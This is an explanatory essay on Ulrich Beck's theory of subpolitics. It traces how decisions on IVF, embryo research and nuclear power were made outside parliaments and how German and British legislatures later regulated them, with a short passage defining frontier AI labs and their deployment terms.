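# Subpolitics: how far decisions that reshape society have moved from legislatures to technology firms

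## What is subpolitics, and what did Beck claim?

Subpolitics is the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's name for decisions that shape society but are made outside parliaments, cabinets and elections. A company that puts a new chemical on the market can be engaged in subpolitics, and so can the neighbours who go to court to stop its factory. Beck argued that by the 1980s the decisions with the deepest effects on daily life in Western countries came from laboratories and boardrooms, while elected politicians answered for results they had neither planned nor chosen.

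Beck states the idea most fully in "Opening up the Political", the last chapter of *Risk Society* (1992), a translation of a book published in German in 1986. Beck (1944–2015) wrote it while working in Bamberg and later held a post at the university in Munich. The text is essayistic and often sarcastic. In the preface, Beck warns readers not to expect empirical social research and describes the contents as theory "without any methodological safeguards". He offers many examples and few measurements. His statements about how much power has moved are a diagnosis that evidence from later decades can support or contradict.

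The book came out around the time of the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986, and Culver, Egner and colleagues (2011) remark in *Revisiting Risk Society* that its publication could not have been timelier. Scott Lash and Brian Wynne, who introduced the English edition, put sales of the German edition at about 60,000 copies in five years, a figure very few works of post-war social science had reached. By the end of the century the theory had a critical literature, and Adam, Beck and van Loon (2000) collected a volume of it in *The risk society and beyond*.

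### Manufactured risk

The concept of subpolitics grows out of Beck's account of risk, a word he uses more narrowly than most people do. He uses it to mean dealing with "hazards and insecurities induced and introduced by modernization itself". Beck concedes that Columbus took risks too, but they were personal, and the word then suggested bravery. Stored radioactive waste endangers people who never agreed to the danger, including some not yet born.

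These newer dangers also tend to escape the senses. People could smell the filth in a medieval street, but detecting radiation or pesticide residues requires instruments and a theory of what the readings mean. Beck cites a German expert council that reported in 1985 that mothers' milk often contained significant concentrations of DDT and two other toxic substances. The pesticides and herbicides that had contained them were off the market by then, and the council could not determine where the residues came from. A nursing mother could not notice the danger herself or blame anyone in particular for it. She depended on scientists to tell her that it existed, so whoever has the authority to define a danger, such as a laboratory, a court or a newspaper, holds a kind of political power.

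Industrial society had ways of dealing with older kinds of accident. In a 2010 conversation that Culver and colleagues recorded, Beck called insurance the key answer, because it turned a dispute over who was to blame for a worker's crushed arm into a technical matter of premiums and payments. That works when an accident has a place, a date and an end. Beck wrote in 1986 that nuclear plants were neither privately insured nor insurable. He overstated this, since insurers do cover reactor operators up to a capped sum, but the cap supports his point because the ordinary calculation of risk fails beyond it.

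Beck called the whole situation "reflexive modernization", meaning that industrial society now had to deal with the consequences of its own success. He did not think the change was complete. Conflicts over who gets the wealth continued, but by the early 1970s at the latest, West Germany also had conflicts over who bears the dangers. If a danger comes from the way a factory makes its product, removing the danger means reopening decisions about the product and the machinery, which had always been the firm's own business.

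### The divided citizen

Beck argues that these matters had been the firm's own business because industrial society rests on a "divided citizen". As a *citoyen*, a person votes, joins a party and expects that nobody may exercise power without the consent of the governed. As a *bourgeois*, the same person works, invests and looks after private interests. Only the first role counts as politics. Someone may vote on Sunday for a party that promises to protect a trade, and on Monday go back to designing the machine that will abolish it. The vote is subject to debate, majority decision and review, but the machine can go on sale without any of these.

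Beck argues that industrial society was only ever half democratic. Parliament held part of the power to structure society and exercised it under democratic rules, while the rest lay with companies, which were free to invest, and scientists, who were free to inquire. Two beliefs made this division seem reasonable. People equated technical progress with social progress, so they thought new technology needed no separate approval. They also supposed that more or less inescapable constraints determined technology's direction, which left nothing to vote about.

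Nobody plans the social changes that come out of the second part. People do research or try to make a profit, and in doing so they overturn the conditions of everyday life. Beck calls these changes side effects, meaning social consequences that the decision-maker did not intend and does not answer for. In *Living in the world risk society*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, Beck (2006) applied the term to ecological and financial dangers but not to terrorism, which he treated as intended catastrophe.

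Beck gives two reasons why this arrangement held for so long. Visible class inequality gave politics a task of its own, building the welfare state. Technology also changed life slowly enough, or within narrow enough limits, for governments to keep up and for people to accept the remaining changes as progress. He thought both conditions had weakened since the 1970s. The welfare state was largely in place and no longer inspired people, while microelectronics, reactor technology and human genetics were starting to alter work, safety and the family. Beck thought society was changing at a revolutionary pace in areas that nobody labelled political, and that commentators of the time who complained of political standstill had overlooked this.

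At this point technical and economic action becomes what Beck calls a third entity, between politics and non-politics. The law still protects investment and research from demands for parliamentary consent, so this action is not politics, but its effects are now too large and too widely noticed for it to count as non-politics. Beck calls this hybrid sub-politics and defines it as a condition "in which the scope of the social changes precipitated varies inversely with their legitimation". Legitimation is the process by which a decision gains the consent or authority of those it binds, for example by a vote in parliament.

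Beck's definition makes more sense as a description of a gap between a technology's effects and the democratic authority behind it than as a formula. If legitimation fell as the scope of change rose, small innovations would have plenty of it, but nobody votes on a new brand of soap. Beck himself uses the word "misproportion" when he returns to the definition later in the chapter. On this reading, firms and laboratories never had much democratic authority for what they did, which troubled few people while the effects were modest. The effects then grew without an increase in that authority. For any technology, one can ask how wide the gap is and whether some law or public procedure has narrowed it. Medicine is Beck's extreme case, because doctors can develop a technique and put it into practice inside their own clinics.

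### One word for a loss and a gain

So far, "subpolitics" has meant what firms, laboratories and professions do through investment, research and products, or techno-economic subpolitics. In the same chapter, Beck also applies the word to what looks like the opposite, the activity of citizens' groups, protest movements, the courts, the press, and physicians or nuclear physicists who take critical positions within their own professions. He calls this cultural and social sub-politics. A shorter name for it is civic subpolitics.

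Beck argues that civic subpolitics is a product of democracy's success. Citizens spent two centuries winning rights against the state, then began to use them. A government cannot rule the way candidates promise when anyone may challenge its decisions in court, attack them in print or obstruct them with a sit-in. Beck finds the older expectation of how government should work close to monarchy, with voters choosing a ruler for a fixed term and then doing as they are told. Power therefore moves from parliament to companies and laboratories, and to active citizens.

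Beck draws his examples from West Germany. In disputes over reactors, experts and counter-experts contradicted each other so thoroughly that judges had to decide, and judicial review became almost a normal stage in deciding whether and where to build a nuclear plant. Ministries commissioned expensive studies and ignored the results until television or the news weekly *Der Spiegel* reported them. Beck even includes private life. Couples who decide whether to have children change the outlook for pensions and the labour market, and the constitution prevents the legislature from interfering in that decision. This example stretches the concept considerably, since a couple planning a family has no programme and no opponent, but it shows that subpolitics can include any choice with large public consequences made by someone other than the government.

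The two senses of subpolitics have different implications for democracy. Democracy loses something when a firm's investment determines how millions of people will work and their representatives hear of it afterwards. But if residents force a hearing on a reprocessing plant that the authorities would have approved without scrutiny, democracy has probably gained. Beck describes citizens' initiatives and protest movements as forms of experimental democracy. He also notes that the press serves advertisers and depends on circulation, and he allows that one can criticise the new political culture for excesses that tend towards mysticism. Editors and the heads of protest groups also raise the usual democratic worry, because nobody elects them.

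The two kinds also affect each other. Beck observes that when a company claims its emissions are technically unavoidable, public pressure turns that supposed necessity into one option among several. The chemical industry was already answering its accusers with full-page advertisements. Once a firm has to defend a choice in public, it has admitted that it could choose differently, and the threat of losing market share gives it a reason to keep defending itself. In 1986 Beck saw only the beginnings of this. He thought mass unemployment protected companies from scrutiny, because the hope of economic recovery took precedence over questions about their methods.

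### From the laboratory to the petrol station

Over the following decade, Beck's emphasis moved from the first kind of subpolitics to the second. A 1988 book, published in English as *Ecological Politics in an Age of Risk*, still focused on what he called organised irresponsibility, in which many institutions help to produce a danger and none of them has to answer for it. *Die Erfindung des Politischen* (1993), published in English as *The Reinvention of Politics* (1997), is more hopeful. It argues that an active and devolved civil society can sustain the claim that modernity is inherently democratic. An essay with the same main title opens *Reflexive Modernization* (1994), the joint volume by Beck, Lash and Giddens. Beck's lecture *Nalézání politična* (1996), which a Czech sociological journal printed, likewise connected the ecological crisis with the politicisation of society.

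Beck anticipates two objections in *Izumitev političnega*, the Slovenian translation of the 1993 book's seventh chapter. He asks whether subpolitics stops exactly where serious politics begins, with armies, foreign policy, growth and jobs. He also asks whether it survives only as long as the state backs it with law and money, in which case a stronger subpolitics would need a stronger political centre. Both objections have force. A citizens' group that wins in court depends on the state to maintain the court and enforce the judgment. A company's freedom to invest likewise depends on property and contract law.

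In 1997 Beck published an article titled "Subpolitics: Ecology and the Disintegration of Institutional Power", and he reused the title for the fifth chapter of *World Risk Society* (1999). By then he was describing subpolitics mainly as direct politics, in which individuals take part in political decisions without going through parties or parliaments, often across national borders.

Beck's main example was the Brent Spar, a floating oil storage and loading buoy in the North Sea that Shell no longer needed. In 1995 Shell planned to sink it in the deep Atlantic, with the British government's approval. Greenpeace activists occupied the structure, television broadcast the pictures, and motorists, above all in Germany, began to buy their petrol elsewhere. Shell abandoned the plan on 20 June, the same day Prime Minister John Major defended it in the House of Commons. Beck enjoyed seeing car drivers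 band together against an oil company. He also noted that the episode upset the official political order, with the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, siding with the protesters against the British prime minister.

The Shell boycott is a good example of politics that goes around governments. Customers, most of whom had no vote in Britain, defeated a plan that a lawful authority had licensed, and their only means was to buy petrol elsewhere. It is also a cautionary example, because Greenpeace later apologised for having greatly overestimated the oil left on board. Part of the public case against Shell was therefore wrong, and there was no procedure for holding Greenpeace to account for the mistake. The boycott also had favourable conditions, since petrol is much the same at every station and avoiding Shell took a driver perhaps five more minutes. Customers have less leverage where a product has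 few substitutes, or where the people it harms are not the people who buy it.

### What Beck did not claim

Beck's argument does not describe a conspiracy, although he compares research laboratories and executive suites to revolutionary cells. He writes that business and science make policy by their own means, and he sees "nothing disreputable" in it. Firms draw up their plans in secret to hide them from competitors. He does not blame the problem on bad character either, and he sharply distinguishes the power of a profession from the personal power of its members. The handful of researchers who were transforming human reproduction were employees whom a clinic could dismiss. Their work had large effects, but they had little influence, and most of them were thinking about the next result and their own careers. Replacing them with more scrupulous people would not change the structure.

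Beck's claim is about who sets the direction of technology, and it leaves the state with considerable power. State politics, he says, keeps its monopoly over foreign and military policy and over the use of force for internal security. The state also pays for much research and writes the laws that soften a technology's worst effects. It may even use the police to push a technology through, as disputes over large-scale projects in West Germany had shown. But a government that can clear demonstrators from a building site may still have had little say in whether the technology should exist.

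Beck thought that outside constraints dominate only if people let them, and he called business decisions political to stress that they could have gone another way. He doubted that parliament could take back all such decisions, and he put more trust in protected criticism from courts, the media and dissenting professionals.

### Frontier AI labs and deployment terms

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable general AI models. A general model can draft a contract, write software and answer a medical question, whereas older systems did a single job. A model is at the frontier while few or no others can do more, and it drops out as better ones appear. The labs sell access to their models to the public and to other businesses, which build them into their own products.

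After training a model, a lab sets its deployment terms, which cover whether and when to release the model, to whom, for which uses, and how the model behaves. The lab may keep the model for its own staff, offer it to selected customers or open it to anyone with an account. In all of these cases the model runs on computers the lab owns or rents, so the lab can alter or withdraw it later. If the lab instead publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Some of the terms are written rules, including the usage policy, which lists what customers may not do. Others are built in through training, which makes the model refuse certain requests and handle others in a particular way. Customers can read a usage policy before signing, but the trained behaviour is harder to inspect, and they learn much of it by using the model.

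## How does a decision come to be made outside parliament?

A company invests, a scientist publishes, and a ministry drafts a regulation once there is something to regulate. Beck explains this sequence over some thirty pages of *Risk Society*, and the parts of his explanation are easier to judge in the order they take effect.

### From the investment plan to the minister's desk

Decisions can be made outside parliament first of all because companies are free to invest and scientists are free to inquire. In West Germany, the federal government told parliament in its *Kabinettbericht zur künstlichen Befruchtung beim Menschen* (1988), a report on artificial fertilisation, that Article 5 of the constitution guarantees freedom of research without reservation, so a statute would have to confine itself to a few indispensable rules. It added that other constitutional values, such as the protection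 of life, could justify banning particular kinds of research. In practice, researchers can start work without giving reasons, and the legislature has to justify any intervention.

Beck says industry has two advantages over the state. It decides on its own investments, and it alone puts new technology to use. The state can fund research and pass laws, but neither lets it choose what companies develop. Beck notes that parliament votes at most on whether to support microelectronics or genetic technology, usually to protect jobs and the country's economic future. It does not vote on whether the country should have these technologies in the first place.

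Choosing a technology usually means choosing an investment, and competition leads companies to keep that decision secret. Politicians and the public therefore learn of the choice after the company has made it. Even then they may not recognise it as a choice about society, because it reaches them as a new product or a new plant. Beck writes that no committee was ever asked "whether" to pursue human genetics. By the time there were hearings and the churches protested, the work had been under way for years.

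Once a company has invested in a technology, it needs a return, so anyone who points to a side effect threatens the company's capital and its employees' jobs, and perhaps the government's economic policy as well. People then have to assess the side effects while a great deal depends on the answer. The effects are hard to establish in any case, so everyone with a stake in the technology has a respectable reason to wait.

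Beck illustrates the state's lateness with a 1979 timeline by the political scientist Martin Jänicke. The problems that industry causes today come from yesterday's investments and the inventions of the day before. Government will respond tomorrow at the earliest, and its measures may start to work the day after that. The delay prolongs the damage. It also means that the government keeps regulating choices that are no longer open, because companies are already inventing and paying for the next generation of machinery before a rule for the current one takes effect. In Beck's example, once scientists confirm at European level that formaldehyde can cause cancer, the existing policy on chemicals threatens to collapse, and ministers have to produce a bill or a spending plan in a hurry.

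*Incomplete Modernity*, Dissent's review of the book, describes the state in Beck's account as an "ineffective, post-facto regulator". "Post-facto" is accurate, but "ineffective" goes a little further than Beck, who grants that laws and subsidies do something. He complains more that ministers must defend a technology they did not choose and deal with the harm it causes, because voters hold a government responsible for whatever happens during its term. Beck calls industry's authority in these matters borrowed, because elected politicians must repeatedly win public consent for it. He thinks politicians present the result to voters as their own idea because they have no alternative to offer.

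The sequence fits some industries better than others. A nuclear reactor needs a site and a permit, so a judge can stop it before it runs. There may be no such opportunity to stop a company from reorganising its offices around computers, or a hospital from trying a new procedure.

### Progress in place of a vote

According to Beck, the belief that technical progress is social progress worked as "a type of consent in advance" to goals and consequences that nobody had yet described. The belief had some basis in experience. During the post-war boom, economic growth rebuilt a ruined country and made comforts that only a few had enjoyed available to most households. People could see the benefits of new technology at home, so it was reasonable to expect more of them.

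The way people talked about damage protected this belief. Trade unions, employers and researchers described job losses, outdated skills and health hazards as "social consequences" of technological change. Each one then looked like a secondary problem for a particular group, to be dealt with separately and later. People could argue fiercely about the consequences without questioning the technology. Unions and employers did most of the arguing, but they agreed on the technology and both dismissed its opponents as Luddites.

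Beck thought microelectronics exposed the weakness of this approach. Managers had long explained the layout of a factory or the ranks in an office as technical necessities. But a programmable computer serves many purposes, so managers have to choose what kind of organisation they want before they can make full use of one. Most researchers in the 1980s still studied how many jobs would disappear and which skills would lose their value, and they often reached reassuring conclusions. Yet a company could leave the jobs as they were and reorganise everything around them, including the division into departments, the links with customers, the flow of information and the monitoring of employees' performance. Beck observes that a company can bypass the unions in this way. He calls his forecasts only "semi-empirical", and they do not rest on a survey of firms. Still, the example shows how two sides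 can negotiate carefully over the consequences of a technology and overlook the decision about how to organise the company.

By 1986 Beck believed that faith in progress was failing, even among scientists, but he also wrote that this loss of faith changes nothing about the course of technology. The two claims fit together if faith in progress only made people content with new technologies, and other factors brought those technologies into use, namely the freedom to invest and do research, secrecy, and money already spent. A public that lost this faith would then get the same technologies but resent them more.

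### Medicine as the extreme case

Beck develops the argument most fully for medicine, where he thinks outsiders have the least say. He accepts that doctors aim at health and have often succeeded, but he lists large changes that came with their success and that nobody had adopted as a goal. By his figures, acute illnesses accounted for 40 per cent of deaths at the start of the twentieth century and only 1 per cent by 1980, while the share from chronic illnesses rose from 46 to more than 80 per cent.

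Part of this shift is good news, since people who survive an infection live long enough to develop a slower disease. But Beck is concerned that doctors became able to detect many conditions they could not cure. More and more people therefore lived for years with a diagnosis, and their families, schools and employers had to cope with it unprepared. He cites a suicide rate among dialysis patients about six times that of the general population. Long illness became the normal end of life without any party having campaigned for it.

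Beck's main example is in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which was then new. A doctor gives a woman hormones so that several eggs mature at once, removes them in an operation and fertilises them with sperm in a laboratory dish. After two or three days, when an embryo has four to eight cells, the doctor places it in the womb. The technique was meant to help infertile couples have a child, but Beck is more interested in what else it made possible. A single woman could have a child by an anonymous donor. Embryos outside the body could be frozen, used in experiments or genetically tested. Beck asks who should decide which embryos are good enough to implant, and by what right.

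### IVF in West Germany up to 1986

Beck writes that Germany alone had more than 70 births through in vitro fertilization from 1978 to 1982 and over 500 by early 1984, while expert commissions all over the world were still drafting their final reports.

These figures cannot be right for West Germany. The first German IVF baby was born in Erlangen on 16 April 1982, according to DW's *Test-tube adult* (2012). *Kontroll- und Gestaltungsoptionen in der Reproduktionsmedizin* (2002) gives the same year for West Germany and 1984 for East Germany. The Bundesregierung counted only 624 West German IVF children by December 1986. The Spanish translation of Beck's book, *La sociedad del riesgo*, also places the births in the Federal Republic, so the English translator probably did not introduce the error. Beck's count begins in 1978, when the world's first IVF baby was born in England, so he may have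 mistaken international totals for German ones.

The mistake makes IVF seem to have spread faster in West Germany than it did, but events still happened in the order Beck describes. Five medical teams offered IVF there in 1982. The birth in Erlangen set off a heated public debate, and DW reports that Siegfried Trotnow, the doctor responsible, met considerable resistance from other experts. In May 1984, the federal ministers of justice and research appointed a working group under Ernst Benda, a former president of the Constitutional Court. Its members came from science and medicine, the two large churches, law, philosophy, employers and trade unions. The Benda Commission delivered its report on 25 November 1985, and the justice minister published a first draft bill on 29 April 1986. By the end of that year, 36 teams were offering IVF, about seven times as many as in 1982, and parliament had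 still not passed a law on it.

An Austrian Parliament paper on reproductive medicine lists the Benda group, Britain's Warnock report and a Bundestag inquiry into genetic technology as examples of the search for solutions across Europe. Austria's science ministry had begun its own preparations in 1984. Beck was right that commissions in many countries were at work while clinics treated patients.

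On 18 March 1986, almost four years after the Erlangen birth, a commission drawn from several ministries of the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate judged IVF ethically and legally acceptable for married couples who used their own eggs and sperm, provided other treatments had failed or offered no hope (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, *Fortpflanzungsmedizin*, 1986). Most clinics, Beck reports, were treating only married couples anyway, so the commission largely approved what doctors were already doing. It might well have reached the same view in 1981, when a refusal would have disrupted little. By 1986, a refusal would have meant closing working programmes and disappointing the couples on long waiting lists.

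Beck also argues that earlier debate would have had little effect, because nobody can study a technique's social consequences until it has been used on people. Before then, critics can only speculate, and specialists can easily dismiss speculation. By the time there is evidence, the technique is already in use. He compares this to a legislature that debates a law only after it has taken effect.

The argument explains why a parliament in 1980 could not have known how IVF families would turn out, but not why the Bundestag left matters of principle alone. Members did not need follow-up data to decide whether doctors should be allowed to freeze embryos or treat unmarried women, and they had nearly four years between the English birth and the German one to do so. They did not use that time, which suggests that ordinary political inattention mattered too.

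### The professional power circle

Engineers and nurses also have expert knowledge, but Beck does not think they can change society as doctors can, because they lack what he calls the professional power circle. To have it, a profession must control its own research, which gives it new techniques, and set the content of training, so that the next generation shares its standards. It must also apply its knowledge in organisations it runs itself, which Beck considers the hardest condition to meet. Nurses and social workers do not control the research. Social scientists do the research but rarely get to apply it. Engineers apply their knowledge in companies, under the company's standards. Only doctors meet all three conditions, because they have the clinic, where they do research, teach and treat patients.

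This is why Beck says that legislature and executive are united in the clinic. An elected government that wants to change family life has to work indirectly, by passing laws, spending money or informing the public. Each of these takes time and depends on other people, who may object, delay or soften the measure. A medical team that has found a working technique can use it on the next patient, so outsiders have no time to intervene between the adoption of the goal and its execution.

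Beck writes that medicine has no parliament and no executive, but two pages later he writes that it is its own parliament and its own government. He probably means that doctors do the work of both without an agenda, an opposition, a recorded vote or the other features that let outsiders follow what a parliament does.

The German medical profession wrote its own rules on IVF before the state did. The scientific council of the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer) proposed guidelines, and the association's board adopted them. In 1985, months before the Benda Commission reported, the annual congress of German doctors welcomed them and recommended that the regional medical chambers turn them into professional rules. The association printed them in *Richtlinien zur Durchführung von In-vitro-Fertilisation (IVF) und Embryotransfer (ET)* (1988). The guidelines were better than no rules,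 but doctors proposed, adopted and endorsed them, and were also to apply them.

Donor insemination has a similar history. In 1970 the doctors' congress stopped treating it as a breach of professional ethics, although both large churches rejected it without exception. Doctors had practised the method for decades by the time the federal government wrote its report. The government still had no figures on how many West German children had been born from it, and so was poorly placed to supervise it.

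Beck extends the argument to the courts. A judge in a malpractice case has to ask what competent treatment would have been, and only doctors can answer. Doctors have also changed what counts as death. Advances in heart and brain surgery made it possible for machines to keep a heart beating after the brain had failed. Lawyers then had to rely on medical diagnoses to settle whether such a patient was alive.

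Beck overstates his case when he treats the clinic as almost closed to outside influence. The constitutional limits on research that the government described in 1988 also applied to doctors. The profession was not always eager to keep the power he ascribes to it. In 2013 its congress declared that only the legislature had the authority to settle such questions, and the Bundesärztekammer (2020) later repeated this view.

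### Change without intent

A politician who pushes a reform through parliament usually knows what it is meant to change and gains standing if it succeeds. Beck argues that in subpolitics, people's awareness and power may not match their effect on society, as with the clinic employees who were transforming human reproduction.

Surplus embryos are a good example, though Beck does not discuss them. In the mid-1980s even the best IVF centres achieved a pregnancy in fewer than 30 per cent of attempts, and each new attempt meant another operation to collect eggs. Some doctors wanted to spare their patients that operation so, as the German federal government explained, they fertilised more eggs than they needed for one attempt and froze the rest. When the first attempt succeeded, nobody had a use for the leftover embryos. Governments then had to decide whether to let scientists experiment on them,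 a new moral and legal problem that the doctors had created by trying to help their patients.

Practitioners' view of the technique itself was just as narrow. According to *Kontroll- und Gestaltungsoptionen in der Reproduktionsmedizin*, they at first regarded IVF as a kind of bypass around blocked fallopian tubes. They therefore had little reason to expect it to change the meaning of parenthood.

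Beck attributes the step from animal experiments to human patients partly to worldwide competition for scientific reputation. In a University of Kiel dissertation on IVF, Janthur likewise writes that rivalry and the desire for reputation lead centres to stretch the limits of what they attempt. Beck compares appealing to medical ethics to trying to deal with a monarchy's power by discussing the morals of the royal household.

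Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, at least not for long. After the uproar of 1982, every German doctor who offered IVF must have known that many people saw it as a change in the family. It is more accurate to say that considering this change was not part of the doctor's job. Beck's point about power also applies better to a clinic than to a company. A salaried geneticist may gain only a publication, but the owners of a firm whose technology succeeds gain money and a stronger position in dealing with the government, as Beck's own remarks on industry imply. These owners have power, even though they still lack democratic authority.

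### Six tests for subpolitics

The six tests below condense Beck's account so that readers can apply it to other decisions. He does not provide a checklist, so the selection and wording are not his.

1. The decision changes the lives of people whom nobody asked. An IVF patient agrees to her treatment, but the child it produces cannot, and other people have to live with a new idea of what a parent is.
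2. No vote comes first. A law that requires official approval before use would mean that the decision fails this test. A vote on subsidies would not, because it leaves aside whether the technology should exist.
3. Debate begins after use. What counts is debate that could still lead to a refusal at little cost, so a newspaper article about a coming invention is not enough.
4. One body makes, applies and judges the rule. The test is no longer met once somebody independent of that body can find a violation and do something about it.
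5. The state answers for consequences it did not cause. Ministers have to explain, regulate or pay for the effects of a choice that others made.
6. The makers do not see themselves as changing society. They describe their work as treatment, research or business, and they leave its wider effects to others.

Most decisions will meet some of these tests and fail others, and the results can change as laws and institutions do. When an independent central bank raises interest rates, it affects millions of people without a vote on the increase. But a legislature has given the bank its task, and its governors know they are steering the economy. The bank therefore fails the sixth test and arguably the second. IVF in West Germany met all six in 1982. By the end of 1986 it still met most of them, though the public argument had made the sixth harder to meet and the draft bill had begun to cast doubt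 on the fourth.

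## Did legislatures catch up with the technologies Beck wrote about?

By the end of 1986, West Germany had a draft bill on IVF but no law. Beck closes "Opening up the Political" with three possible futures for parliaments and technology, which he says can overlap.

### Beck's three futures

In the first future, governments carry on as before. They put growth and jobs first, support whatever industry develops, and add a few environmental corrections when the damage shows. Beck thought this the most likely outcome, because most politicians and scientists of the time favoured it. It also worried him, because a government that takes the blame for dangers but will not interfere with their source loses credibility, and frightened voters may then want a strong leader.

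The second future extends parliamentary control to technology. Beck lists several proposals, including parliamentary checks on companies' plans and "modernization parliaments" in which experts from different fields would assess and approve new projects. Another proposal, modelled on the welfare state, would insure people against damage to their health from pollution without requiring them to prove which factory caused it. Beck agrees that debate should come before investment, but he expects a great deal of bureaucracy and objects that the whole plan assumes society can be steered from a centre.

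Beck prefers the third future, "differential politics", in which no centre regains control. Courts, the press, citizens' groups and dissenting professionals would monitor companies and each other, with legal protection for doing so. An engineer could report a danger without risking dismissal, a right Beck thinks people should fight for as they fought for the right to strike. Parliament would set framework rules, check that they apply to everyone and help the parties reach agreement. It would spend more time protecting existing rights than choosing technologies.

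Beck writes that governments can use publicly recognised risks to "win back and strengthen democratic parliamentary influence", but a few pages later he writes that modern society has no control centre, which leaves it unclear where the recovered influence would go. Both claims can be true if a parliament can take back particular decisions without regaining control of society's overall direction. For example, it may be able to ban a chemical even if it can't steer the chemical industry.

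The later history of Beck's own examples shows how often that happened.

| Technology | First use | Main laws | What the laws decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVF and embryo research, Britain | First birth, July 1978 | Act of 1990, in force August 1991 | Clinics and laboratories need a licence; research on an embryo must stop at 14 days |
| IVF and embryo research, Germany | First birth, April 1982 | Act of December 1990 | Treatment may continue; embryo research, egg donation and surrogacy treatment are crimes |
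| Nuclear power, Germany | First electricity to the grid, June 1961 | Exit laws of 2002 and 2011 | Commercial reactors must close |
| Genetically modified crops, EU | First large imports, 1996 | Rules of 1990, 2001, 2003 and 2015 | Each crop needs approval before sale; governments may refuse cultivation |
| Microelectronics at work, West Germany | 1970s | None on whether to adopt it | Companies decide, subject to rules on monitoring staff |

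### IVF and embryo research

Britain's government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982, four years after the first IVF birth. The Warnock Report of 1984 accepted IVF, recommended a licensing body and proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos in the laboratory. In February 1985 Members of Parliament voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have ended embryo research, and its opponents defeated it only by using up the time for debate. In 1990 the House of Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow the research.

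Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, nobody may create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a licence. Parliament banned some acts outright, such as keeping an embryo past the 14-day limit or placing one in an animal. A new public body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), grants the licences, inspects the clinics and writes the detailed rules, which the health secretary lays before Parliament (HFEA, *Code of Practice*, 2009, opening page). In *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism*, the lawyer Jonathan Montgomery called the Act the first attempt in English law at a comprehensive framework for making medical science democratically accountable.

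That is a fair description of the change in oversight, because doctors no longer made, applied and judged their own rules. But Parliament was regulating a treatment that doctors had already decided to offer. Clinics had been providing IVF for well over a decade when licensing began, and there was little prospect that anyone would close them. The fight in Parliament was about research.

German legislators prohibited more. The Federal Law Gazette's *The Embryo Protection Act* (1990) sets a penalty of up to three years in prison for fertilising an egg for any purpose other than a pregnancy in the woman it came from. That rules out egg donation and the creation of embryos for research. A doctor who carries out a surrogacy treatment faces the same penalty, but the surrogate and the intended parents do not. The Act also limits transfers to three embryos per treatment cycle and forbids doctors to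 fertilise more eggs than they may transfer to the woman in that cycle. The Bundestag, the German parliament, aimed this provision at the surplus embryos that IVF had created, and it required doctors to change how they worked.

*Wandel in der Implementation des Deutschen Embryonenschutzgesetzes*, a study of how people have applied the Embryo Protection Act, reports that the German Medical Association derived a "rule of three" from the Act's provisions on egg numbers. Many fertility doctors, and the courts, later adopted a more liberal reading, which lets German clinics match pregnancy rates abroad. The ban on egg donation stayed in place, though patients who can afford it may travel to countries such as Spain. The rules on egg numbers probably loosened because they depend more on medical judgement. A court needs a doctor to explain how many eggs a patient's treatment requires, but not to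 tell whether an egg came from another woman.

Doctors could still get ahead of the Bundestag where the Act was unclear. In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice acquitted a Berlin doctor who had tested embryos for genetic defects and then reported himself to the prosecutors. The Bundestag responded in 2011 by banning such tests, with exceptions for serious hereditary illness and for defects likely to cause stillbirth or miscarriage. An ethics committee must first agree to the test, and an approved centre must carry it out. The Bundestag has now answered Beck's question about who may choose among embryos, but only after the practice had begun.

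Imports posed a different difficulty for the ban on embryo research. In 2000 the scientist Oliver Brüstle applied for public money for a project that needed imported embryonic stem cells, according to *German Stem Cell Act*, an article on the later law. Scientists abroad had destroyed embryos to obtain such cells, which would have been a crime in Germany. The Bundestag's *Stem Cell Act* (2002) banned imports in principle, partly to keep German demand from causing the destruction of more embryos elsewhere, but made an exception for older cells, with a cut-off date of 1 January 2002. In April 2008 the Bundestag moved the date to 1 May 2007, according to *Legal regulation of stem cell research in Germany*, a guide from DRZE, a German centre for bioethics. This let German laboratories use newer cells from abroad, though they still could not make their own.

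The clearest bans covered things nobody was yet doing. The 1990 German Act punishes human cloning and the alteration of human germ cells, which pass genes on to children, with up to five years in prison. Dolly the cloned sheep was born six years later, and precise gene editing arrived more than twenty years later. British law also prevents the birth of a genetically edited child, according to *Gender-based prohibitions in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act*, an analysis for the charity PET. Beck had argued that critics can only speculate about a technique's consequences before it is in use. Legislators avoided this problem by objecting to the act itself, and their task was easier because no clinics were offering these techniques and no patients were waiting for them.

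### Nuclear power

West Germany had a nuclear law before it had nuclear electricity. The Atomic Energy Act took effect in 1960, and the country's first nuclear power plant, at Kahl in Bavaria, began supplying the grid on 17 June 1961, according to DW's *Germany shuts down its last nuclear power stations*. One of the Act's stated purposes was to promote nuclear energy, so the early law was not a sign of parliamentary restraint. But it did require permits, which opponents could challenge in court.

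Some projects failed without any decision by the Bundestag. Power companies planned a plant to reprocess spent nuclear fuel at Wackersdorf in Bavaria. Police fought long battles with demonstrators at the site. The companies abandoned the project in 1989, after they found that they could have the fuel reprocessed in France for less. Protest and delay had raised the plant's cost, so civic subpolitics contributed, but the companies made the final decision for commercial reasons.

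The Bundestag's first decision to leave nuclear power began as an agreement between the federal government and the power companies. In June 2001 they settled how much more electricity each plant could produce, which worked out at about 32 years of operation per plant. The Bundestag wrote the agreement into law in April 2002. In 2010 a new majority gave the older plants eight more years and the newer ones fourteen, according to *Operating times and electricity volumes of German nuclear power plants*, a history by BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety. The extension provoked large protests, including a human chain of 50,000 people from Stuttgart to the Neckarwestheim plant, according to *Nuclear power in Germany*.

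An earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima reactors in Japan on 11 March 2011. Within days, Angela Merkel's government arranged for Germany's oldest reactors to shut down for three months under an administrative order. The power company RWE sued over its plant at Biblis, and in 2013 the courts held the order unlawful, partly because the authorities had not given the company a hearing.

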